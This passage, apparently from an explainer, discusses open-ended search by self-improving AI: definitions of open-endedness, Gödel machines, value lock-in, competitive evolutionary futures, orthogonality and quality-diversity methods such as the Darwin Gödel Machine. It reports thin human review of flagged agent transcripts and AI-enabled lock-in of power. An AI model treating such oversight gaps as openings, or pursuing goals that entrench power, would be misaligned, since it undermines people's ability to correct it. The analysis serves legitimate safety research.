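# Open-ended search by self-improving systems: getting stuck and irreversible lock-in

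## What are open-ended search, getting stuck and lock-in?

Open-ended search is a process that keeps producing things an observer finds new and can learn from, without aiming at a fixed final goal. The standard example is biological evolution, and another is human technology. Researchers in artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in software, took up the idea in the early 1990s. AI developers have recently returned to it as a way for systems to keep making discoveries when human training data runs short. A self-improving system changes its own code, training or methods, and so changes how it makes later improvements.

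A self-improving system that searches in this way can produce new things for years and still find little that anyone wants. It can also make discoveries that nobody can undo, and a few of these could fix who holds power, or which values prevail, for a very long time. People disagree about what is valuable, so saying that a search found "little of value" is meaningless without specifying the standard and whose it is.

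### Searching with a goal and without one

A company might use a program to design solid electrolytes, the materials that carry charge through a solid-state battery. The program makes a small change to a recipe, a simulator predicts how well the new material conducts, and the program keeps the change if the predicted conductivity rises. The simulator is the evaluator, which is whatever scores candidates and so determines which ones the search keeps. A laboratory test, a person or another AI model could also be the evaluator.

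A search like this often ends at a local optimum, which is a design that no small change improves, although better designs exist further away. A region is a group of similar designs among which the search can move easily. Another region may contain a far better material, but if every route to it passes through worse materials, the evaluator rejects the first step and the program stays where it is.

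Without a goal, the program keeps a material because it differs from earlier ones, which it stores in an archive so that it can branch from them later. It has no peak to get stuck on. But being different is a weak requirement, since a random number generator produces something different nearly every time and nobody would call that discovery.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, gave a definition that rules the random number generator out. A system produces a sequence of artifacts (materials, game strategies, articles, anything) and an observer watches. Having seen the artifacts up to time t, the observer forms a statistical model and uses it to predict the artifact that will arrive at a later time T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how far off that prediction is, and E[…] averages over whatever is random in the system. The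 system is open-ended for that observer if and only if it meets two conditions:

- *Novelty:* for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- *Learnability:* for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that if the observer stops learning at any point, every later artifact is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict. Learnability means that the more of the history an observer has seen, the better it predicts any given later artifact.

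Hughes and colleagues apply the definition to a television that shows random static. The observer gradually learns the statistics of the static, after which no frame is harder to predict than any other, so the static doesn't meet the novelty requirement. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary new channels, each switch may surprise the observer, but having watched the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one, so the sequence doesn't meet the learnability requirement. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft may be open-ended to a student of aerospace engineering, but a mouse could not learn from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of the subject might find nothing new in them.

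Observers also have limited time. Google DeepMind trained an agent called AdA on a space of 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world. AdA kept acquiring new abilities, but the novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues therefore class it as open-ended over a horizon of roughly one month.

Read literally, the definition requires every extra artifact to improve every later prediction, so a single uninformative artifact breaks learnability. Novelty is easier to satisfy, because each surprise only has to exceed the last, even if the margin keeps shrinking. More importantly here, neither condition includes value. The observer's interests enter only through the loss, meaning the features the observer tries to predict, so an endless series of novel, learnable but useless ceramics would count as open-ended. Hughes and colleagues want developers to steer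 open-ended systems towards knowledge that benefits humanity, but this requires an external value constraint, a standard of good and bad outcomes that is set outside the search and that the search cannot rewrite.

### Machines that improve themselves

In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Salvaggio (2026) quotes this passage at the start of a sceptical essay, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Good's certainty is doubtful, because each round of improvement might require more resources than the one before. His argument also doesn't explain how the machine would tell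 an improvement from a mistake.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed one answer in 2003, a theoretical design he named the Gödel machine. Its initial program has a part that acts in the world and a part that searches for mathematical proofs. The machine also holds a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and a utility function, which is a formula for what counts as success. The proof searcher works through possible proofs until it finds one showing that carrying out a certain rewrite now yields more expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. The machine rewrites itself only after finding such a proof, and the rewrite may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

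The design is clever because it compares a rewrite with continuing to search. Continuing to search includes all the better rewrites the machine might find later, so a rewrite that passes must be better than those as well as the status quo. Schmidhuber argued that the machine therefore cannot get stuck on a local optimum, given its axioms and utility function.

To keep that guarantee, the machine must pass over good rewrites whose benefit it cannot prove. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. The limit is much stricter in practice, because nobody knows how to prove that a given change to a large neural network will help. A Gödel machine that finds no proofs stays as it is, and one with a poorly chosen utility function proves gains in the wrong thing. Later designs, such as the Darwin Gödel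 Machine, accept changes based on test results instead of proofs.

### Moving, stuck, locked in

Suppose the battery company runs its program without a goal, and the program is exploring sulfides. Every week it finds compounds that are new to chemists, who learn something from each one about the next. But all of the compounds break down in moist air and give off toxic gas, so the company cannot sell any. By the company's standard this is a low-value region, though a chemist who studies sulfides might value the same output highly. The program is still moving, and nothing in particular keeps it among the sulfides, so it might be working on oxides by next month.

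Whether the search leaves the region depends on q, the chance that any one step takes it out. Suppose for now that q never changes, and let W be the expected number of steps until the search leaves. The search always takes at least one step, and with probability 1 − q it is then still in the region with the same expected wait ahead. So W = 1 + (1 − q)W, which gives W = 1/q. If q is one in a million and the program tries 1,000 candidates a day, one per step, the expected wait is 1,000 days. The chance of leaving within the first 100 days is about 9.5 per cent.

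A search is stuck if it could leave a region but is unlikely to do so within the time that matters. A program that would take 1,000 days on average to leave is stuck for a company that needs a product in 100 days. The same program is only slow for a national laboratory with a twenty-year budget, because it will almost certainly escape in that time. Faster computers that test ten times as many candidates a day would cut the average wait to 100 days.

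Self-improvement changes this arithmetic because q is no longer constant. A program that rewrites its own methods might learn to search more widely, and q would rise. It might also become so good at sulfides that it hardly ever proposes anything else, and q would fall. If q starts at one in ten and halves with every step, the search has about an 81 per cent chance of never leaving the region, even though escape is possible at every step. Faster computers would not change that chance. In the extreme case, q is exactly zero and the region is an absorbing state, which the search cannot leave once it has entered.

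Lock-in concerns the state of the world rather than the position of the search. Suppose the program discovers a material that makes one government's weapons impossible to defend against, and that government uses its lead to stop anyone else from catching up. The program may go on exploring new regions for decades without getting stuck, while the distribution of power stays as its discovery left it. A program can also get stuck among sulfides without locking anything in, if the company can switch it off and start again from an older design.

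In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) say that an important feature of humanity's long-term future is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then, and a much smaller set of outcomes has any non-trivial probability afterwards. These probabilities are those of an imaginary, extremely well-informed observer who has seen the histories of millions of civilisations like ours but still treats things like the weather as chance. We can't consult such an observer, so any claim that a particular event would lock something in is partly a guess.

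Human extinction is the clearest example of lock-in. A less obvious one is a future in which independent groups send colonists into space in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. In that case, the absence of anyone in charge is locked in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman worry most about global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set.

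Lock-in is not bad by definition. A lasting institution with poorly chosen and inflexible values could be an existential risk, but the paper notes that liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive in the long run. Many people would also welcome an unbreakable ban on certain weapons, which would be a form of lock-in. The paper's main claim is that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human) would make it feasible to keep almost any set of values in force for millions of years, by storing the values without error and having AI systems carry them out. The paper discusses only briefly whether anyone would do this.

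Two related ideas are weaker than lock-in. Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on early events that could have gone differently. For example, factories tool up for whichever electrolyte happens to come first, and switching later costs money, but they can switch. An irreversible discovery is a finding whose effects nobody can undo, because it destroys something, spreads too widely to be recalled or gives someone lasting control. A published recipe is irreversible in this sense, but most published recipes lock in nothing because little in the long run depends on them.

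### How far self-improvement has come by late 2026

AI companies disagree about what recursive self-improvement is. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some use the term for any contribution by AI to better models, while others use it only for AI that does the work fully autonomously. In the loose sense, it has been going on for years. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic uses the strict sense, a system that designs and develops its own successor without people, and says "we are not there yet".

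Anthropic does report delegating a great deal of work to its model Claude. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged. In one experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and recovered roughly 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

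In September Anthropic added a broader measure, the share of its model research and development that Claude "leads", which means that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. The share was 26 per cent, up from below 1 per cent in February, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A separate copy of Claude made the ratings, which is a reason to treat the exact percentage with care. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks and aims for an automated researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he puts the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60 per cent.

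The best outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees, without payment. They estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other laboratories lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. They tentatively guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of it.

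Outsiders cannot check that guess. Anthropic had the right to redact, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed more than half of the evidence the researchers found most informative. The claim that some acceleration took place seems well supported, but estimates of its size and of AI's share in it rest largely on METR's judgment.

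If the estimate is about right, it implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' labour than in overall progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, so doubling the total requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power to test ideas. If labour and experiments matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, which brings Cotra to a very uncertain figure of about ten times. That figure depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights, but Anthropic's staff informally report a similar number, around twelve.

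None of this amounts to a loop that runs without people. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The measured gains are also in tasks whose answers a program can check. Salvaggio describes a test in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but kept following approaches that had plainly failed. At Anthropic, people still do most of the work of choosing problems, judging when to give up on them, and supervising the agents, although they see little of what the agents do. IT之家 reports that the company's monitoring software flags roughly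 100,000 transcripts each week, of which about 50 go to a human reviewer.

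## Can a search produce endless novelty and still find little of value?

It can, and the argument takes only a few lines.

1. An open-ended search keeps producing artifacts that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from.
2. A search can do this forever inside a region whose contents score poorly by a given standard of value.
3. So anyone who expects such a search to reach valuable things needs a further premise. Either valuable things are so common that any search runs into them, or the things the search keeps tend to be valuable.

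Step 1 is just Hughes and colleagues' definition, and step 2 is easy to prove. Most of the serious disagreement is about whether one of the premises in step 3 is true.

### An endless search can leave most things out

An open-ended search can run forever and still never produce some kinds of artifact. A program that lists the even numbers has this kind of gap, because it never finishes and never reaches an odd number, but it is not open-ended, since an observer would soon learn the rule. If we take any sequence of artifacts that meets both conditions of Hughes and colleagues and paint every artifact blue, an observer who has noticed the paint will predict the colour without error and find everything else exactly as hard to predict as before. The painted sequence is therefore still open-ended, even though it never includes a red artifact.

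Value, like redness, could vary separately from novelty and learnability. If it does, the battery company's program could go on finding instructive but unsellable sulfides forever. Someone who values learnable novelty for its own sake would deny that value can vary this way, and so would reject the argument at step 2.

Covering everything would not help much either. A program that printed every possible text of 100 characters, using 26 letters and a space, would eventually print every good poem of that length, but there are about 10¹⁴³ such texts, so no computer would ever get through a noticeable fraction of them. If a search ignores value and a share p of its candidates are valuable, it has to try 1/p candidates on average to find a valuable one. If one recipe in twenty makes a usable electrolyte, a program that tries 1,000 a day takes about half an hour on average to find one. If one in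 a trillion does, the average wait is 2.7 million years.

A search is more productive when its evaluator favours valuable candidates. Suppose a fraction p of candidates are valuable, and the evaluator is k times as likely to keep a valuable candidate as a worthless one. The valuable share of what the search keeps is then kp/(kp + 1 − p). If k is 100 and p is one in ten, this share is about 92 per cent. If p is one in a million, it falls to about one in 10,000, so almost everything in the archive is worthless even though the evaluator is fairly good.

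This changes if new candidates inherit the qualities of the ones they branch from. Each round then multiplies the ratio of valuable to worthless candidates by k, so three rounds at k = 100 raise the valuable share from one in a million to about one in two. But if valuable candidates are slightly less likely than others to survive, k is below one, and the same multiplication gradually removes them.

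### When whatever spreads takes over

Suppose the candidates are programs that copy themselves. One lineage grows by 5 per cent a generation and another by 3 per cent, and the faster one starts with 1 per cent of the total. After t generations the ratio of the faster lineage to the slower is (1/99) × (1.05/1.03)ᵗ. The two are equal when t = ln 99 / ln(1.05/1.03), which is about 239 generations. The faster lineage passes 99 per cent after about 478 generations, whatever the value of either lineage, because the result depends only on their growth rates and starting shares.

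The slower lineage still grows to more than a million times its original size by generation 478, so someone who cares about the absolute number of good things has little reason to object. But if the computers can hold only a million programs and crowding slows both lineages equally, the slower one's expected number of copies falls below one after about 957 generations. Deleting just 1.9 per cent of the faster lineage in each generation would prevent this by holding the shares steady, though somebody would have to keep doing it and be able to tell the lineages apart.

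Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s, had no such correction. Its programs copied themselves in a shared memory, and their only goals were to survive and replicate. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) recounts that the simulation produced arms races between parasites and hyperparasites (parasites of parasites). Researchers valued this as science, but hardly anyone would want the parasites themselves.

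The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to humanity's descendants in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He described two futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while everything people care about gradually disappears. In one, minds that run as software replace more and more of their mental functions with standard modules, until efficient organisations remain but nobody in them is conscious. In the other, minds that only work gradually outcompete minds that spend time on play, art and friendship. Bostrom concluded that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a worldwide policy that changes which traits help a mind reproduce.

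The spread of farming may have been a milder case. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives it as a precedent for an evolutionary future, defined as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. This was a long decline if judged by a forager's health, but someone who values cities, writing or the number of people now alive would say it made most good things possible. Assadi's definition leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be bad.

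How well such cases predict the future depends partly on whether what powerful agents want will keep depending on what helps them compete. Advanced AI is the main reason to think it might not. AI systems need not age or die, and if one's values drifted, its owners could restore an earlier version. There is also a strategic argument, which Assadi traces to Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, that a group with uncompetitive values can grow as fast as its rivals and pursue those values once it is secure. This works only if defence eventually becomes much easier than attack and the group is willing to wait.

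Even after many redesigns, the group's successors must also still want what the founders wanted. Checking this takes effort, and a rival that doesn't care what its successors value can skip it. If the checks reduce growth by two percentage points, the calculation above applies again, and a careful group that starts with 99 per cent of the world's resources has half of them after 239 generations. If machines can verify one another with little effort, the reduction might be close to zero. It is hard to say which is more realistic, but a group that never checks may end up with no descendants that resemble it.

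Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a strong advantage for defence. If nothing else could prevent one, its probability is at least the chance that all three conditions fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of holding when the previous ones have failed, that probability is at least 12.5 per cent. Getting it below 1 per cent would require a chance of about 78 per cent for each condition. These figures assume that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems, and they depend on guesses about how likely each condition is.

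Competition might even favour good values. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), an essay series partly co-written with Fin Moorhouse, discusses how. People who care about others far in the future have a reason to save more than people who want to consume now, so their share of the world's wealth should grow. In the terms used above, k would be greater than one for altruism. But the same process favours any patient goal, including a wish to fill the galaxy with monuments to oneself, and it may be too slow to matter if people make the big decisions soon.

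### Evolution as a case study

The best evidence that an unguided search can find value is biological evolution, which apparently did. Ecoffet and colleagues examine evolution as if somebody had run it to produce beneficial general intelligence. It would be an odd method for that goal, since it favoured only survival and reproduction. Yet it produced humans, who use birth control, ask where their desires came from and build institutions around justice or love. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that nearly everything of moral worth comes from people going beyond what evolution selected for.

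This argument is strong because it does not depend on luck alone. Reasoning evolved because it was useful, but a general ability to reason can also be used to examine one's own drives. If that holds for any sufficiently general reasoner, a search that favours capability could produce moral reflection as a by-product, without any external constraint on values.

However, this is a single case, and it is subject to a selection effect. Only beings who can reflect can ask whether evolution leads to reflection, so they would find that it had done so on their own planet even if it almost never does elsewhere. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould doubted that human-level intelligence would arise again if evolution started over. Ecoffet and colleagues call the evidence on evolution's repeatability nuanced, with no straightforward conclusion.

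People also judge evolution by preferences that evolution and culture gave them. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly argue that modern people assessing moral progress will naturally find that history has moved towards modern values. Even by those values the record is mixed, because humans, the most reflective species on Earth, now keep tens of billions of animals a year in miserable conditions. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

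People's freedom to ignore their reproductive interests may also be temporary. Incomes today are far above subsistence, so a family or a country can do many things that don't help it compete. Assadi notes that this period could turn out to be brief if wealth eventually stops growing and populations keep rising. Evolution did produce beings who can question their drives, but the last few centuries are little evidence of whether such beings would last under stronger competition.

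### Would better reasoners have better values?

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012, is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The standard illustration is a superintelligent machine that wants only to make paperclips. It could understand that its goal is trivial and came about by accident, and still go on making paperclips. If such a machine is possible, general reasoning does not guarantee moral reflection, and humans may be unusual in having both.

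*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes this claim about what is possible from the much stronger claim that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. The weaker claim refutes the view that a capable search must end well, but it doesn't show that such a search will probably end badly.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts the weaker claim but disputes the stronger one. It argues that a paperclip maximiser would have to keep translating "paperclip" into new terms as its understanding of physics changed, and resist changes that would make its motives more adaptive. Both tasks take effort, so over time the maximiser should lose to systems that pursue capability directly. On this view, competition favours intelligence that seeks more intelligence, which rules out a universe full of paperclips but does not guarantee a good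 outcome for humans.

The essay also lists findings that would count against it, such as capable models that keep their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world. A commenter offered ants as a counterexample, since they thrive by fitting their surroundings closely, without being clever. The reply was that ants are not competing to run the universe, and that humans could change their environment faster than they could adapt. That is true of ants, but a large population of simple, fast-copying programs might adapt much faster. Translation could also take very little effort for a machine that spends its first million years gathering resources and starts on the paperclips afterwards. By the essay's own account, the hardest problem for its argument is a different gap, that a system with a stupid goal might only need to win once.

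Moral realism, the view that there are facts about value that don't depend on what anyone thinks, gives another reason for optimism. If such facts exist and reasoning can uncover them, capable reasoners should converge on them, much as physicists from different countries converge on the same physics. A search that produced better and better reasoners would then move towards value without anyone steering it.

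The reasoners would also have to care about what they discovered. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider two possibilities. If moral beliefs motivate people automatically, those who suspect that the truth would require large sacrifices have a reason not to look into it. If people can believe that something is right without being motivated to do it, everyone could know the truth and ignore it. In this second case, a paperclip maximiser could be an excellent moral philosopher, so the orthogonality thesis and moral realism can both be true.

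If there are no such facts, there is less reason to expect convergence. Two people might both decide that only happiness matters and still disagree about which experiences are happiest, and about what kinds of brains or computers produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk, which they model as random movement in a plane. Two people who start at the same spot and go ten metres are still close together, whatever direction each chose, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. In the model, the expected distance between them grows with the square root of time. The model assumes that nothing pulls the walkers towards a common destination, so it illustrates what happens if moral realism is false, but a realist would reject that assumption.

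### Discovery without an objective

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that a fixed objective often blocks great discoveries, because the stepping stones to an invention rarely look like the invention. Early electronic computers needed vacuum tubes, but the people who developed the tubes were not trying to build computers, and a search that scored every device on how well it computed would have discarded them. Stanley and Lehman saw the same pattern on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking the ones they liked. Stanley bred a picture of a car from one that looked like an alien's face, without having set out to make a car. Picbreeder helped inspire novelty search, an algorithm that rewards results only for being different.

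These examples are good evidence that aiming directly at a distant goal can fail, but weaker evidence that a search without aims finds valuable things, because people chose what to keep in each case. Visitors to Picbreeder kept the pictures that appealed to them, and manufacturers kept making vacuum tubes because customers wanted radios. Nobody had an ultimate objective, but human taste or demand decided every step, so the link to human value was strong. A search that runs for years without people would need some other link to what people value.

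Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, would require that link to be extremely detailed. His *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless goals inherited in detail from human morals shape it. In one of his examples, a mind with nearly every human value except boredom, the dislike of repetition, might spend the rest of time replaying one perfect experience. An open-ended search avoids this disaster because it has to keep producing new things. But Yudkowsky thought any one of several such omissions could ruin the future, and novelty protects against only one. It would not prevent Bostrom's future of efficient organisations with nobody conscious inside.

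Defenders of open-ended intelligence reject this standard. David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, who introduced the term in the 2010s, see intelligence as a process by which agents and their goals form, rather than as skill at reaching goals set in advance. If goals form along the way, it seems arbitrary to judge the process by what people wanted in the early twenty-first century. Similarly, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* largely grants that human values are fragile but doubts that value in general is, if value means richer thought, understanding and beauty.

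They have a point about present values. Most societies since the invention of farming accepted slavery or the subjugation of women, often without noticing that anything was wrong, and today's values probably contain mistakes of the same kind. But the values that replace them won't necessarily be better. Telling an improvement from a change requires some criterion, and Yudkowsky replied that the only one available is in human heads. A defender of open-ended intelligence can propose a different criterion, such as growth in complexity or understanding. An open-ended search will almost certainly do well by that criterion, but largely because it measures roughly what the search already produces.

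### What counts as little value

The same output can be nearly worthless by one standard and close to ideal by another:

| Standard | What a low-value outcome looks like | Can an unguided search easily avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| A battery company's needs | Thousands of new compounds, none stable in air | Yes, if usable compounds are common |
| Freedom and plenty for everyone | New technology alongside poverty or coercion | Perhaps, if wealth is widely shared |
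| Human values in full detail | An inventive civilisation with no conscious members | No |
| Total wellbeing, without an upper limit | A happy civilisation that never leaves its own galaxy | No |
| Growth of intelligence or complexity | Stagnation or endless repetition | Yes, almost by definition |

*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, is the most systematic attempt to find out which kind of standard is more plausible. They call a moral view easygoing if many likely futures come close in value to the best feasible one, and fussy if very few do. They measure closeness using gambles. A future is worth 10 per cent of the best feasible future if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 10 per cent chance of the best and a 90 per cent chance of extinction.

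Moorhouse and MacAskill think most plausible views are fussy, partly because value may be a product of many factors rather than a sum. Their toy model multiplies five factors, which might include happiness, freedom and diversity, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. One draw in a thousand beats 0.48, and only about 1.5 per cent reach half of that. A single bad factor is enough to ruin an otherwise excellent future, just as severe chronic pain can spoil a life that is otherwise going well.

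Views that set no upper limit on value are fussy for a different reason. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society confined to the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible. Capping how much good things can count does not necessarily make a view less fussy. If harms count separately, and a pleasant civilisation around one star already gets more than halfway to the cap, a civilisation spread over 10²² stars could lose most of its value by using one part in 10²² of its resources for something terrible.

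These results depend on assumptions that many people would not share. Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly consider views that can rank every possible future and assign each a number, and they suspect that most people's preferences don't have that structure. Someone who simply wants their family and friends to do well in a tolerable world doesn't need other galaxies for that. One reply in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* also warns against picturing a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value as barren or hollow. Even today's world without its pain and harm might score no higher. A search that finds "little of value" in this sense could still produce a world that most people would be delighted to live in.

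The worry about endless novelty is much weaker if value is common. In the toy model, value becomes common if the only change is to add the five factors instead of multiplying them. About 69 per cent of draws then reach half the value that the best one in a thousand achieves. No experiment can settle whether to add or multiply, because the question is about what matters.

Valuable things can also be rare and still easy to find, if they are useful to whatever drives the search. Only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for working wings, yet flight evolved more than once because it helped animals to reproduce. Knowledge may be similar, since almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that usefulness alone takes the search far enough. A person who reads to be well informed will own fewer books than a person who wants to own as many as possible, and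 a civilisation that values knowledge only as a tool will probably gather less of it than one that values it for its own sake.

It might also be enough for a minority to aim at what is valuable and bargain with everyone else. For example, people who want a comfortable life near home could keep the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to those who care about total wellbeing. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, provided that neither could profit by threatening to create things the other finds terrible. After working through arguments like these, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from less than 1 per cent of what it could be to between 5 and 10 per cent.

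## How do self-improving systems try to avoid dead ends?

Even when everyone agrees on what is valuable and a program can measure it, a search may never reach it. In the battery example, the program got stuck at a local optimum because every small change to its best recipe made the material worse. Some problems, which researchers call deceptive, are harder still because following the score leads the search away from the goal. A self-improving system can run into both kinds of trouble when it edits its own code. An edit that helps now may block a better design later, while the first step towards that design may make the system worse.

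### The robot in the maze

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley demonstrated deception with a simulated robot in a maze, most fully in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). An evolutionary algorithm bred small neural networks that steered the robot. In the ordinary version of the experiment, it favoured networks whose robots finished closest to the exit in a straight line. The harder of the two mazes had dead ends near the exit, and the correct route began by leading away from it. A robot that drove into a dead end scored well, while one that set off the right way scored poorly, so the algorithm discarded the beginnings of real solutions. It solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, no better than choosing parents at random, which solved it in 4.

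Lehman and Stanley then replaced the score with a measure of novelty:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the place where a robot finished, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest places where other robots finished, including earlier ones from an archive. The novelty score is the average distance from x to those places. If k is 3, a robot that stops 10, 20 and 30 centimetres from its nearest neighbours scores 20 centimetres. A robot that stops in an unexplored corridor, 2, 3 and 4 metres from its neighbours, scores 3 metres. Once many robots have finished in a dead end, another robot that finishes there scores almost zero, so the search favours robots that finish elsewhere. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs.

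This is strong evidence that a plausible score can be useless, but it doesn't show that novelty alone finds what people want. A robot counted as different only if it finished somewhere else, and the walls limited where it could finish. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, so that robots could wander off indefinitely, novelty search solved the maze in only a few runs out of a hundred, and its advantage over the ordinary score was no longer significant. It also mattered that they compared where the robots finished. If they had compared wheel movements instead, the archive might have filled with unusual ways of driving into the same dead end.

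### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search doesn't select for quality, so its archive can fill with designs that are unusual but bad. Quality-diversity search keeps the best design of each kind. In MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, people choose a few features that distinguish designs and divide the range of each into bands. Every combination of bands is a niche. The program picks a stored design at random, changes it slightly, and measures the features and quality of the result. It stores the new design if its niche is empty or holds a worse design.

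The battery company might sort materials by cost and by stability in moist air, with ten bands for each, which makes 100 niches. A stable oxide that conducts poorly would then survive, because it competes only with materials of similar stability and cost, and not with the sulfides. If mediocre oxides are a step toward a good battery, the program can still build on them.

Designs that look inferior can also become useful when circumstances change. Antoine Cully and colleagues, in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), used MAP-Elites to store about 13,000 ways for a six-legged robot to walk. After they damaged one of its legs, the robot tried promising gaits and, in less than two minutes, found one that worked. A search for the single fastest gait would have discarded nearly all the stored gaits.

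Somebody still has to choose the features. If nobody at the company had thought of moisture, the program might have sorted materials by cost and hardness and filled all 100 niches with sulfides that break down in air.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the idea of an archive to software that rewrites itself. Their system breeds coding agents, which are language models wrapped in code that lets them read, write and run programs. The language model stays frozen. An agent edits only the code around it, such as its tools, its instructions and the order in which it does things. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine would need a proof that an edit helps, whereas this one just makes the edit and tests the result:

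1. *Archive.* The run starts with a single agent. The archive stores every later agent that works, along with its test score.
2. *Choice of parent.* The system draws parents from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
3. *Diagnosis.* A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
4. *Self-modification.* The parent carries out the proposal on its own code, which produces a child.
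5. *Test.* The child attempts ten coding tasks. If it shows that it can still edit code, it usually goes on to a larger set.
6. *Admission.* The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of test tasks it solved and n is its number of working children. An agent that solved half of the tasks and has four working children gets w = 0.10. An agent that solved only 30 per cent and has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to branch from the weaker one. The paper calls the second factor a novelty bonus, but it is quite unlike the novelty score in the maze. It counts how often the system has already branched from an agent, and never measures how different that agent is from the others.

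Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench (real problems from open-source Python projects) and Polyglot (programming exercises in several languages). The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on a sample of SWE-bench, in a run that took about two weeks, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on all of Polyglot. The starting agent could only view or overwrite entire files. Through self-modification, its descendants gained tools for changing a few lines at a time, and a routine that attempts a task several times and uses a language model to pick the best attempt.

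The line of descent that led to the best SWE-bench agent includes two drops in score, at iterations 4 and 56. A program that kept only improvements would have abandoned that line. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with a part missing:

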